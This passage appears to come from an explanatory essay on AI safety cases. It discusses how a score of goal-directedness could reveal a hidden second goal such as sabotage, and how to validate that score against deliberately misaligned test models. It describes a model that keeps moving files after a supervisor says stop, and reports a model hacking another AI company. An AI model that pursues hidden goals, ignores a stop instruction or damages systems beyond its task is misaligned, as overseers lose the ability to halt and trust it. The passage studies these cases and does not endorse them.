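Averaging over many decisions can hide evidence of a second goal. Suppose that in one of 10,000 decisions the model takes an action that had a 1 in 1,000 chance if its task were its only goal, but was nearly certain if it also had the second goal. Including the second goal improves the prediction of that action by ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. Averaged over all 10,000 decisions, the improvement is only 0.0007 nats, even though that action might have been the sabotage the safety case was supposed to rule out. An evaluator would have to check the largest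 improvements as well as the average, and expect some false alarms among so many decisions.

The developer would have to show that the score detects dangerous goals. The deliberately misaligned models that Anthropic trains could serve as test cases. If the score flagged all 20 such models in a trial, the developer could be 95% confident that it would miss no more than about 14% of similar models. Suppose the developer initially thought there was a 1% chance that its new model had a dangerous goal. If the score misses 14% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, a result that did not flag the new model would lower that chance to about 0.16%.

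In the invented example for the August formula, this would reduce the term for unknown pervasive misalignment from 2.5 units of harm to about 0.4. That reduction would meaningfully strengthen a safety case, and a developer could argue for it without claiming that the score measures agency in general.

The weak point is the phrase "models like them". Many of Anthropic's deliberately misaligned models behaved inconsistently or confessed when questioned, so they may be much easier to detect than a capable model whose bad goal arose naturally. A score based on a model's internal activity might do better than one based on behavior, but it would have to detect a goal that nobody had described, which the probes in the grid-world study did not have to do.

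### High scores and good goals

Even a score that met all these conditions would need careful interpretation, because a strongly goal-directed model can have good goals. Anthropic wants its models to have some goal-directedness of this kind. It trained Opus 4.6 to have stable traits such as honesty and concern for others, and hoped the model would carry them into new situations as a wise and morally serious person might. A model that did this reliably could score highly on MEG for the goal of following its constitution, and a low score for that goal would be a bad sign.

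A safety case can't realistically assume that a model has low goal-directedness overall, because customers pay for models that can finish long assignments. It has to address which goals the model pursues and what the model does when those goals conflict.

Suppose a supervisor tells two models to stop while they are moving a company's files to a new server. One finishes the job before stopping because its main goal is to complete the task, while the other stops at once because its main goal is to follow its supervisor's instructions. An evaluator could find that each model uses its full abilities to pursue its own goal, giving both a goal-directedness (GD) score of 1. To tell the models apart, the evaluator would have to compare the two goals in a situation where they call for different actions, and could then simply record which model stopped.

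A model can cause harm without having a bad goal. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's August analysis concentrates on intentional harm, whereas most of what went wrong at OpenAI before one of its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face was incidental. A model can damage systems it has no wish to harm because they block the result it was asked for. Even an accurate score showing that the model had no secret goal would not rule out this kind of damage.
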